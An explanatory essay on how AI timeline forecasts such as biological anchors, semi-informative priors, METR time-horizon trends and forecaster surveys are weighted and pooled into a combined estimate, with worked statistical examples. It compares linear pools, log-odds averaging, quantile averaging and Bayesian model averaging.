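# Combining forecasting models into all-things-considered AI timelines

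## What goes into a combined AI timeline

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. In much of the older work, the milestone is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Newer forecasts tend to use a narrower milestone, such as AI that can take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Different ways of estimating the date give different answers, so people who need one answer combine them, usually in some kind of weighted average, and then adjust the result for whatever they think the models leave out.

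The models' answers can differ widely. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the published forecasts and rated two models as the best of their kinds. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model ("bio anchors") had a median date for TAI of 2052, while Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model had a median after 2100. A foundation deciding how much to spend on AI risk this decade can't act on both forecasts, and if it picks the model it prefers, it loses whatever the other one gets right.

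Forecasters usually draw a timeline as a cumulative curve, with the year on the horizontal axis and the probability that the milestone has arrived by then on the vertical axis. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall. The median is the year in which it crosses 50%, and the 10th percentile is the year in which it crosses 10%. The probability that the milestone arrives between two dates is the later value minus the earlier one. In Epoch AI's summary, the bio anchors curve is at 8% in 2030, 47% in 2050 and 78% in 2100, while the semi-informative priors curve is at 6%, 11% and 20%. The two models therefore barely differ on the years before 2030. More than half of the gap between them opens between 2030 and 2050, a period to which bio anchors assigns 39% and semi-informative priors 5%. Most of the rest opens between 2050 and 2100, where the figures are 31% and 9%. The semi-informative priors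 median is after 2100, but the model still gives a 20% chance that TAI arrives this century.

### Four kinds of input

The most direct method is trend extrapolation, in which a forecaster picks a quantity that has been rising steadily, guesses what value corresponds to the milestone, and extends the trend to find the date. The best-known quantity is the time horizon. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need for it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically and about every 135 days in 2025. By March, when Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the longest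 measured horizon had risen from about five hours to about twelve. The 95% interval for the newer figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few tasks that were hard enough.

Guessing the value that corresponds to the milestone is harder than measuring the trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called Automated Coder (AC), which is AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's August forecast, doubted whether any finite time horizon would correspond to AC. They preferred to extrapolate the coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes programmers faster. Subtract 1 from that factor to get the extra speed, and assume the extra speed grows exponentially. Then

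months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up at AC − 1) / (speed-up today − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at AC. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Today's speed-up is uncertain. METR estimated 1.04 to 1.2 in a study but thought this was too low, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. Using 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and using 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

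Revenue can be extrapolated in the same way. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) started from frontier AI company revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and projected that it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. Growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, and the group treats this method as only some evidence.

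Forecasts from this family of models have changed quickly. The group's April 2025 model gave 2027 to 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone slightly stronger than AC, and its December 2025 model gave 2032. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) used several simple extrapolations from that and similar evidence to get dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

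Bio anchors uses a different kind of evidence. In 2020 Cotra compared the computation needed to train TAI with the computation somebody could afford to buy. She estimated the requirement from biological reference points, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, the computation evolution performed in producing that brain, and the brain's size as a guide to how large a trained network would need to be. According to Epoch AI, these range from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra combined them into one weighted distribution. What developers can afford each year depends on how fast algorithms improve, how fast hardware gets cheaper, and how much more developers are willing to spend. The probability of TAI by a given year is roughly the share of the requirement distribution that lies below what developers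 can afford that year. The original median was about 2050, and Cotra shortened her own to 2040 two years later. Both figures are now outdated. Newer models keep the brain-based requirement and add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model at first gave 2040. With later data on computation and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034.

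Davidson ignored nearly all of this when constructing semi-informative priors, and started from the fact that people have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 without success. After *n* failures in a row, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2). That implies a 50% chance on the first attempt, which is absurd for AI, so Davidson generalized the rule to 1/(*n* + 1/*p*), where *p* is the chance assigned to the first attempt. If each year counts as an attempt, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, and Laplace's original rule gives about a 20% chance of success by 2036. A first-attempt chance of 1 in 100 gives about 9%, and 1 in 1,000 gives about 1.5%. Davidson also tried counting attempts by the amount of research and computation, which accumulate faster as investment grows, and weighted the different versions. The central estimates,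 published in 2021, were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

Extending the calendar-year version to the end of 2026 hardly changes its estimate. With a starting chance of 1 in 100, six more years without the milestone lower the chance for the coming year from 0.61% to 0.59%. This version counts those years only as failures, regardless of progress such as ChatGPT and what followed it. The versions that count research effort would change more, since investment has grown so much, but they also treat every year without the milestone as evidence that it is difficult.

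The remaining family consists of other people's opinions. In the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, 738 of the 4,271 machine learning researchers invited responded, and their median date for human-level AI was 2059. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. It is hard to see why those dates should be 69 years apart. Forecasting groups have usually predicted earlier dates than the surveyed researchers. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, had a median of 2043 in Epoch AI's review. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median in October 2022 was 2039. By December 2025, a figure combining Metaculus with the prediction market Manifold gave a 50% chance by 2030.

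These inputs do not all forecast the same event. An Automated Coder could exist for some time before anything comparable to the Industrial Revolution happens, and the survey questions describe neither event. Averaging the dates assumes that the gaps between the milestones are small compared with the gaps between the methods. That assumption was fair when the methods disagreed by half a century, but it is weaker now that some of them disagree by a year or two.

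### Model output and all-things-considered forecasts

A model output is the result a model produces from a particular set of inputs, before any adjustment. An all-things-considered forecast is what the forecaster believes after weighing that result against other models, arguments that haven't been modeled, and other people's opinions. The two can differ by years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland ran the AI Futures Project's model with his own parameter values and got a median for AC of late 2030. His all-things-considered median was mid-2032, mainly because he suspected the model contained mistakes he hadn't found and thought training data might run short in ways it didn't account for. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead got a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 from the model, but lowered it to 60% in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because 70% seemed too confident.

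Even people who share a model can have very different distributions. In that August forecast, Lifland and colleagues gave all-things-considered medians for AC of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, while Lifland's was October 2070.

Epoch AI sorted its forecasts into two kinds. It treated explicit models as roughly the material for a prior, and the judgements of people and groups as closer to a posterior, a belief that already takes the evidence into account. Forecasters who work on AI have generally read the models. Samotsvety's median moved several years earlier after its members shifted their trust from outside-view models, which rely on the record of similar cases, to inside-view models, which work from the details of AI itself. An average that includes both bio anchors and Samotsvety therefore counts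 bio anchors more than once. This is less of a problem for the surveys, since many of the researchers who answer them have probably given timelines little thought and may never have read Cotra's bio anchors report.

The models themselves also depend partly on opinion. Kokotajlo used a five-month doubling time in the formula above, rather than the roughly 3.5 months he got from Anthropic's staff surveys, partly because he was deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the true figure was longer. The model's output of May 2028 therefore partly reflects their judgement.

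The reaction to METR's November 2026 report shows how much of a forecast can come from outside any model. Lifland and colleagues all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance slightly below 50% on the same evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured progress toward automating AI research, which leaves open whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else. Extrapolating the research trend can't settle that question, but a forecaster still has to assign a number to it.

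### The Open Philanthropy investigations

The best-known early attempt to combine separate models into one timeline came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (*The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). It wanted a view on TAI to guide its long-term grants, so it commissioned a series of "worldview investigations", long reports that each covered one part of the problem. Cotra wrote bio anchors, drawing on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation it takes to match a human brain. Davidson wrote semi-informative priors and a second report on whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year this century. David Roodman fitted a model to the long history of economic output, and its projections imply explosive growth somewhere between 2043 and 2065.

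Dividing the work this way let people criticize the part they knew about. Machine learning researchers reviewed bio anchors and economists reviewed Davidson's growth report, but Roodman's report did not get its own review.

Holden Karnofsky, then the organization's co-chief executive, drew the pieces together in 2021. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, gave more than a 10% chance of TAI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He set these beside the figures he took from his sources:

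| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Bio anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Karnofsky listed the angles, wrote down what he took from each, and stated the conclusion in the last row without using a formula or publishing any weights. A plain average of the three sources would give about 57% by 2100, ten percentage points below his figure.

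Part of the reason is probably that Karnofsky did not treat the rows alike. He filed the survey and bio anchors under probability estimates, but put semi-informative priors under "burden of proof", along with the work on economic growth. He used it there to help decide whether TAI this century is such a strange claim that only extraordinary evidence could support it, and he thought it was not. He took from Davidson's report that the history of AI is short and investment is rising fast, so nobody should be too surprised if TAI comes soon. Someone who read the same 20% as a straightforward forecast would have ended up with a later timeline.

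Karnofsky had defended this style of reasoning seven years earlier in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In sequence thinking, a person follows a single chain of estimates and accepts the result, so one bad number can make the conclusion badly wrong. In cluster thinking, a person considers the question from several perspectives and limits the influence of any perspective that is uncertain, however dramatic its conclusion. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Karnofsky noted that successful prediction systems also tend to combine several models and keep any one of them from dominating.

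For timelines, this is a decent argument against relying only on bio anchors, where a few uncertain inputs can shift the answer by decades. But the essay is mostly about choosing between charities. Karnofsky claimed that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, and he was careful not to claim that it leads to correct beliefs. A cluster thinker may choose a charity without deciding how likely space colonization is, but a timeline is a belief that assigns a probability to each year. The essay gives a funder much more reason to consider many angles before making a grant than to think that the chance of TAI by 2100 was two thirds rather than, say, a half.

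## How the weights are set

Karnofsky published no weights for his estimate of two thirds, but anyone who wants to check it or argue for a different one has to decide how much each source counts. Statisticians have worked on this problem since Bates and Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They argued against dropping the weaker forecast, because it usually draws on data or assumptions that the stronger one lacks. They set the weights from each forecast's past errors and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone.

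Assume that neither forecast is biased, and give forecast 1 a weight of *w* and forecast 2 a weight of 1 − *w*. The variance of the combined error is smallest when

w = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two forecasts' errors and r is the correlation between those errors. Suppose that two forecasters predict dates, and that their errors have standard deviations of 4 and 6 years. The results depend heavily on the correlation:

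| Correlation | Best weight on the better forecast | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 4.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

When the errors are independent, the worse forecast is well worth including. At a correlation of 0.6 it adds almost nothing, and at 0.8 it gets a negative weight, −0.24. The weight is negative because, at that correlation, the worse forecaster tends to miss in the same direction as the better one, by 1.2 times as much on average, so moving away from the worse forecast brings the answer slightly closer to the truth. Bates and Granger regarded negative weights as anomalous.

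### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Equal weights do surprisingly well in practice, although judging by the table, nobody should use them when one forecaster is clearly better. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and found near-unanimous evidence that combining forecasts improves accuracy. A simple average often did as well as the supposedly optimal weights. In a forecasting competition covering 1,001 economic series, the organizers tried two kinds of combination, and the simple average did better.

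Using estimated correlations to set the weights tended to make the combined forecasts worse. Clemen cites a simulation by Bunn and Topping of two forecasts with similar accuracy and positively correlated errors. With fewer than 30 past observations, they got better results by treating the errors as independent. More than thirty years after Clemen's review, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, still found simple averages hard to beat, a result that forecasters call the "forecast combination puzzle".

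Most explanations start from the fact that the formula needs the true standard deviations and correlation, but a forecaster only has estimates. If two equally accurate forecasters have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.8, the correct weight for each is one half. But when someone estimates the weights from ten past forecasts, the formula gives one of the two a negative weight nearly a third of the time. A simple average avoids this problem because its weights are fixed.

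Elliott (2011) pointed out in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that noise can't be the whole explanation. If the optimal weights were much better than equal ones, even noisy estimates of them would beat equal weights. Elliott examined how large the gain could be, using forecasts of economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and few had a correlation below 0.4. Most pairs were also about equally accurate. Equal weights are optimal when the sum of a forecaster's error variance and its error covariances with all the others is the same for every forecaster. Forecasters this similar are always close to meeting that condition.

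Elliott then took 9,015 groups of three forecasters, calculated weights from the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the remaining third. The simple average was more accurate than the weighted average in more than half of the groups.

Elliott roughly estimates that noise in the weights raises the mean squared error by a fraction (m − 1)/T, where m is the number of forecasts and T is the number of past observations. Suppose two forecasters have errors of 4 and 5 years, with a correlation of 0.6. Equal weights then raise the mean squared error by about 8% compared with the best weights, so estimated weights do better only with at least 13 past observations. With errors of 4 and 6 years, equal weights raise it by 27%, so estimated weights need far fewer observations to do better.

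Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a paper also titled *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two of them did better than a simple average of the same methods. Clemen reports that their results also favored ignoring correlations between errors. Bates and Granger had already suggested a method that ignores them, weighting each forecast by the inverse of its past mean squared error. For errors of 4 and 6 years, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. Even if the true correlation is 0.6, the combined error is 4.1 years, close to the best possible.

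### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) sets the weights differently, by treating each model as a hypothesis that might be true. The forecaster gives each model a prior weight, and then updates it according to how probable the model made the data:

new weight of a model ∝ prior weight × probability of the data according to that model.

BMA then rescales the new weights so that they add up to 1. The method assumes that exactly one of the candidates is true. If that's wrong, BMA can put nearly all the weight on a bad model. Suppose an event happens in 50 out of 100 trials, and one model gave it a 40% chance every time while another gave it 70%. Both are wrong, but 40% is closer. Starting from equal weights, BMA puts 99.9% of the weight on the 40% model, and so predicts about 40% for the next trial.

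Stacking is the usual alternative when none of the candidate models is true. It chooses the weights that make the combined forecast perform best, ideally on data not used to fit the models. In this example it would give the first model a weight of two thirds and the second a weight of one third, which produces the correct 50%.

Stacking seems like a better fit for AI timelines, since hardly anyone thinks bio anchors or semi-informative priors is literally true. But stacking needs a long series of predictions to score.

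### One event and no past errors

TAI arrives only once, so no TAI forecast has any past errors from which to calculate weights. BMA can at least make use of the fact that TAI hasn't arrived yet. Unfortunately, that fact says little about which of the older models is better. Start with a weight of 0.5 each on bio anchors and semi-informative priors, which put the chance of TAI by 2030 at 8% and 6%, and suppose 2030 comes without it. The models gave that outcome probabilities of 92% and 94%, so the new weights are

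0.5 × 0.92 / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.94) = 0.495 for bio anchors, and 0.505 for semi-informative priors.

Waiting longer would improve the weights only slowly. The probability of TAI by 2050 is 47% under bio anchors and 11% under the other model, yet if TAI hadn't arrived by then, bio anchors would still have a weight of 0.37. An arrival in the 2030s or 2040s would strongly favor bio anchors, but that evidence would come too late to be useful for the forecast.

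When a milestone hasn't arrived by a given date, the forecasts that were most confident it would have arrived lose the most weight. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave about 50%. If there is no Automated Coder by then, equal weights on the two forecasts would shift to about 0.17 for Kokotajlo's and 0.83 for Lifland's.

Forecasters can learn more, and sooner, from intermediate predictions. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one gives some development a 50% chance by 2028 while the other gives it 10%. If the development happens, the weights become 0.83 and 0.17. Forecasters can check several inputs to Bio anchors this way. Epoch AI lists them: algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training runs doubles every two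 years after 2025.

However, these checks don't test the anchors themselves, which are the most important part of bio anchors. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts the measurable growth in computation with the anchors, which it describes as "intuitively compelling guesses". If the price trend turns out wrong, a forecaster can replace it without changing the anchors. Cotra did derive one rough test of the anchors. They implied that the AI of 2020 should be much less capable than a mouse and only somewhat more capable than a bee, which she thought was not obviously inconsistent with the evidence. This comparison would be hard to turn into a likelihood.

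Semi-informative priors makes no intermediate predictions, so a surprising new ability has no defined probability under the model. Someone could add such predictions, but the resulting score would partly measure the added predictions rather than the original model.

### Weights set by judgement

Without a track record to go on, forecasters have mostly chosen weights by judgement. Cotra did this for the hypotheses inside bio anchors, and Epoch AI's staff later did it for whole models. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train TAI with 2020 methods. Three of them assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and differ in "horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. The central estimates of computation below come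 from Epoch AI, and the weights come from Cotra's report.

| Hypothesis | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (hours to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (months to years) | 10³⁷ | 15% |
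| Evolution: what all animals with neurons computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

Cotra first estimated about a 90% chance that the evolution amount of compute or less would be enough, and about an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be. She then weighted the four hypotheses that require the least compute one at a time. That left 15% for long horizons to bring the total to 80%, and 10% for evolution to bring it to 90%.

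Cotra gave arguments for some of the weights. She gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5%, partly because machine learning needs far more examples than a person does to learn a similar skill. She also cut its weight almost in half because, if so little computation were enough, somebody would probably have built TAI already. She favored medium horizons because an AI that can learn tasks lasting hours or days should be much more useful than one limited to tasks lasting minutes. But she acknowledged that the weights depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

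The last row covers the possibility that the whole approach sets the requirement too low. Cotra had no way to estimate how much computation would be needed in that case, so she assumed TAI would not arrive this century. As a result, the bio anchors curve can't rise above 90% before 2100, whatever happens to computer prices.

These judgements have a large effect on the date. Cotra could see how someone might put the 80% closer to one third. Suppose that person proportionally reduces the weights on the five hypotheses that require the least compute and moves the rest of the weight to evolution or to "none of these". The evolution anchor adds almost nothing to the chance of TAI by 2050, so that chance would fall from 47% to about 20%.

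In the comments on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a reader took David Roodman to be objecting to assigning probabilities to models that contradict each other. BMA allows contradictory models, since it requires that only one candidate be true. A reply raised the more awkward point that Cotra treated the evolution anchor as a soft upper limit, without adjusting it for how much more efficient human-designed training should be than natural selection. It is odd to ask how likely an upper limit is to be true. Cotra mostly avoids this difficulty by defining each weight as the probability that the minimum requirement falls roughly where that hypothesis puts it.

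Davidson went further and used true Bayesian averaging. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, was unsure which version of the succession rule to use, so he put a prior over the versions and updated it on the failure to build human-level AI by the end of 2020. If *p* is the chance of success in the first year, the rule gives 64 straight years of failure a probability of

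(1/p − 1) / (1/p + 63).

The probability of 64 failures is 61% if the first-year chance of success is 1 in 100, and 94% if it is 1 in 1,000. If these two versions start with equal weights, the first ends up with 39% and the second with 61%, and their combined chance of success by 2036 falls from 5.2% to 4.4%. More optimistic versions lose more weight. A first-year chance of 1 in 10 makes 64 failures only 12% likely, so if that version and the 1-in-100 version start with equal weights, its weight drops from 50% to 17%.

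In his central estimate, Davidson gave 30% each to versions that count calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to the possibility that human-level AI is impossible. He set these starting weights by intuition, but the later changes to them follow from Bayes' rule.

Davidson also calculated that if 2025 passed without success, the chance by 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%, largely because five of the sixteen years would be gone. The lower figure now applies, and it is far below the forecasts people were making in 2026, which also took AI's recent progress into account.

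### Equal or judged weights

The best argument for equal weights is that simple averages have performed well in other fields. Equal weights are also harder to manipulate. Someone who already believes in short timelines can always find reasons to give more weight to the model with the earliest dates, and there is no record of the models' past errors to show that this is a mistake.

But that record comes from averaging forecasters who were already fairly good. Elliott suggests that the professional forecasters have similar accuracy partly because the poor ones drop out of the survey. TAI models haven't been filtered this way, since none has been proved right or wrong. Even with a simple average, someone has to decide which models to include, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues warn that adding inaccurate forecasts can make a simple average worse.

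Equal weights also depend on how people count the models. If bio anchors counts as one model and semi-informative priors as another, each gets half the weight. If each of Cotra's six bio anchors hypotheses counts separately, semi-informative priors gets a seventh. Choosing between these counts requires judging how distinct the hypotheses are, and that judgment has to account for correlation between the models.

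Some evidence suggests that weights set by judgment can work. Clemen describes a study in which executives at *Time* magazine forecast advertising sales. Weighting the forecasts by the chief executive's opinion of each person's precision beat a simple average, but weighting them by seniority did not. However, the chief executive had presumably seen how some of these people's earlier forecasts turned out, and no one has seen how forecasts of TAI turn out.

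Derek Bunn proposed a way to make such judgements more systematic. The forecaster states the probability that one forecast will turn out more accurate than another, uses it as the weight, and revises it as results come in. This requires a weaker assumption than BMA, since a model can be closer to the truth than another without being true. In Bunn's simulations, the method did better than minimum-variance weights with fewer than ten past observations, and possibly with fewer than 30. Gupta and Wilton (1987), in *Combination of Forecasts*, developed a version for larger sets of forecasts, in which the forecaster gives odds for every pair. Their version also did well in simulations without a long record of past accuracy. With either method, the forecaster still has to decide what odds to give on bio anchors and state them openly.

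A forecaster can also start from equal weights and move only part of the way towards the judged ones. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and several of the Bayesian methods that Wang and colleagues review work this way. It seems a sensible default for TAI, where the judgements are weak but the models are clearly not equally good, though the forecaster must also judge how far to move.

The choice of weights matters more for later years. Suppose someone gives odds of 4 to 1 that bio anchors will prove more accurate than semi-informative priors, and so weights them 0.8 and 0.2. A weighted average of the two models' probabilities then gives a 7.6% chance of TAI by 2030, compared with 7.0% under equal weights, and a funder planning for this decade can ignore the difference. By 2050 the chance is 40% with the 4 to 1 weights and 29% with equal weights. By 2100 it is 66% and 49%, so a change of weights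 that many people would find reasonable can raise the estimate from about a half to Karnofsky's two thirds.

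## How the forecasts are merged and adjusted

The combined probabilities above for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are weighted averages of the models' probabilities. Forecasters sometimes average odds or dates instead, which can produce quite different timelines from the same forecasts and weights.

### Three pooling rules

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. If forecast i gives a probability Pᵢ(t) that the milestone arrives by year t, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, then

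P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + wₙPₙ(t).

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). It then raises each forecast's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

O(t) = O₁(t)^w₁ × O₂(t)^w₂ × … × Oₙ(t)^wₙ.

The pooled probability is O(t)/(1 + O(t)). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call this rule "averaging log odds".

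Averaging dates, or quantile averaging, fixes a probability and averages the years. If Tᵢ(q) is the year in which forecast i reaches probability q, then

T(q) = w₁T₁(q) + w₂T₂(q) + … + wₙTₙ(q).

On a graph of cumulative curves, the linear pool averages vertically and quantile averaging averages horizontally.

Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone around 2035 and another expects it around 2055, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of five years. With equal weights, the rules give these probabilities:

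| Rule | By 2035 | Between 2043 and 2047 | By 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 25% | 5% | 75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.6% | 45% | 99.4% |
| Averaging dates | 2% | 31% | 98% |

Each forecaster gives about a 5% chance of arrival between 2043 and 2047. The linear pool keeps that figure, while the other rules make those years the most likely. The geometric mean gives them the highest probability because the later forecaster puts the chance of arrival by 2035 at about 1 in 30,000, which sharply lowers the pooled odds of arrival by then.

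The sensible answer depends on why the two people disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing a rule on that basis when nobody can check the forecasts against outcomes. They work on epidemics, but TAI forecasts can't be checked either. A linear pool treats the forecasts as different ways the future could go, so its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. In the example, the variance is 25 + 100 = 125, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 years. Averaging dates treats the disagreement as noise around one true distribution, and the standard deviation stays at five years.

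If individual forecasts are well calibrated but differ from each other, their linear pool is too wide, according to a theorem in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, found that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as the linear pool and a narrower distribution. But experts are often overconfident, and the narrower distribution is then a disadvantage. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reports that the quantile average failed a standard check of statistical accuracy in 28 of 49 sets of expert judgements.

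Some newer methods aim for a width in between. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging the curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) used pools with extra parameters that correct the width to predict the first hard freeze of the Norwegian autumn. They could estimate those parameters from past autumns, but TAI has no equivalent record.

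### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

If exactly one of the models is right, as BMA assumes, the linear pool follows from the ordinary rules of probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and also argues that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In its example, exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A commenter proposed rescaling the results to 100%, but the post's author replied that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

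For timelines, this inconsistency is usually small. With equal weights on bio anchors and semi-informative priors, directly pooling the odds of arrival between 2030 and 2050 gives 16%. Pooling the odds of arrival by 2030 and by 2050 separately, then subtracting the resulting probabilities, gives 18%. A linear pool gives 22% either way.

Averaging odds handles new evidence more consistently than a linear pool with fixed weights. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10%, another gives it 50%, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Averaging their odds gives 57% whether they pool before or after updating. The linear pool gives 63% if they pool first and 55% if they update first. Revising the weights as well, as BMA does, gives 63% in either order.

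The better argument for averaging log odds comes from a simulation that a reader described in a comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Several experts watch the same evidence accumulate, and each stops at a random moment. The expert who stops last knows the most and tends to have the most extreme forecast, so it makes sense to give extreme forecasts more weight, as averaging log odds does. This method beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The reader reported that log odds, or a simple median, also did better on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. AI forecasters are in a fairly similar position to the simulated experts, since they read the same papers and test results and some follow them more closely than others.

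Both rules fail when experts have separate evidence. If everyone starts at 50% and two experts each drop to 25% for independent reasons, the combined probability should be 10%, but both rules give 25%.

The average probability and the geometric mean of odds also fail in opposite directions when one forecaster is badly wrong. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The average probability is about 1%, high enough to make lottery tickets a very good investment, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. But if a single careless forecaster answers 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others answer.

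A reasonable default, then, is to average probabilities across rival models and odds across well-informed people.

### Epoch AI's 2023 review

Epoch AI followed this division in its 2023 review. The forecasts in it are now history, but it is still a good example because the review gives everyone's weights. Eight staff members judged how likely each of five models was to be essentially accurate, and how likely each of five judgement-based forecasts was to be well calibrated. Epoch AI rescaled the answers and averaged them across the staff. These are the results for the models:

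| Model | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions (past shifts to faster economic growth) | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights (the rate of major discoveries in AI) | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation (simulating a human brain) | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |

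A linear pool of the models had a median of 2089. The judgements, combined using the geometric mean of odds with the largest weights on Samotsvety (0.40) and Metaculus (0.23), had a median of 2045.

The linear pool doesn't fit these models perfectly. The brain emulation model forecasts when emulation will be feasible, but TAI could arrive long before that by another route. Semi-informative priors deliberately leaves out most of what people know about AI, so it is hard to say what it would mean for it to be the true model rather than bio anchors. Epoch AI used the weights as a stand-in for the probability of each model's assumptions and warned readers not to take them literally.

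Applying both rules to the probabilities in the review, with Epoch AI's average weights, gives:

| | Models, by 2050 | Models, by 2100 | Judgements, by 2050 | Judgements, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 29% | 51% | 57% | 85% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24% | 51% | 57% | 88% |
| Epoch AI's published result | 27% | 54% | 57% | 88% |

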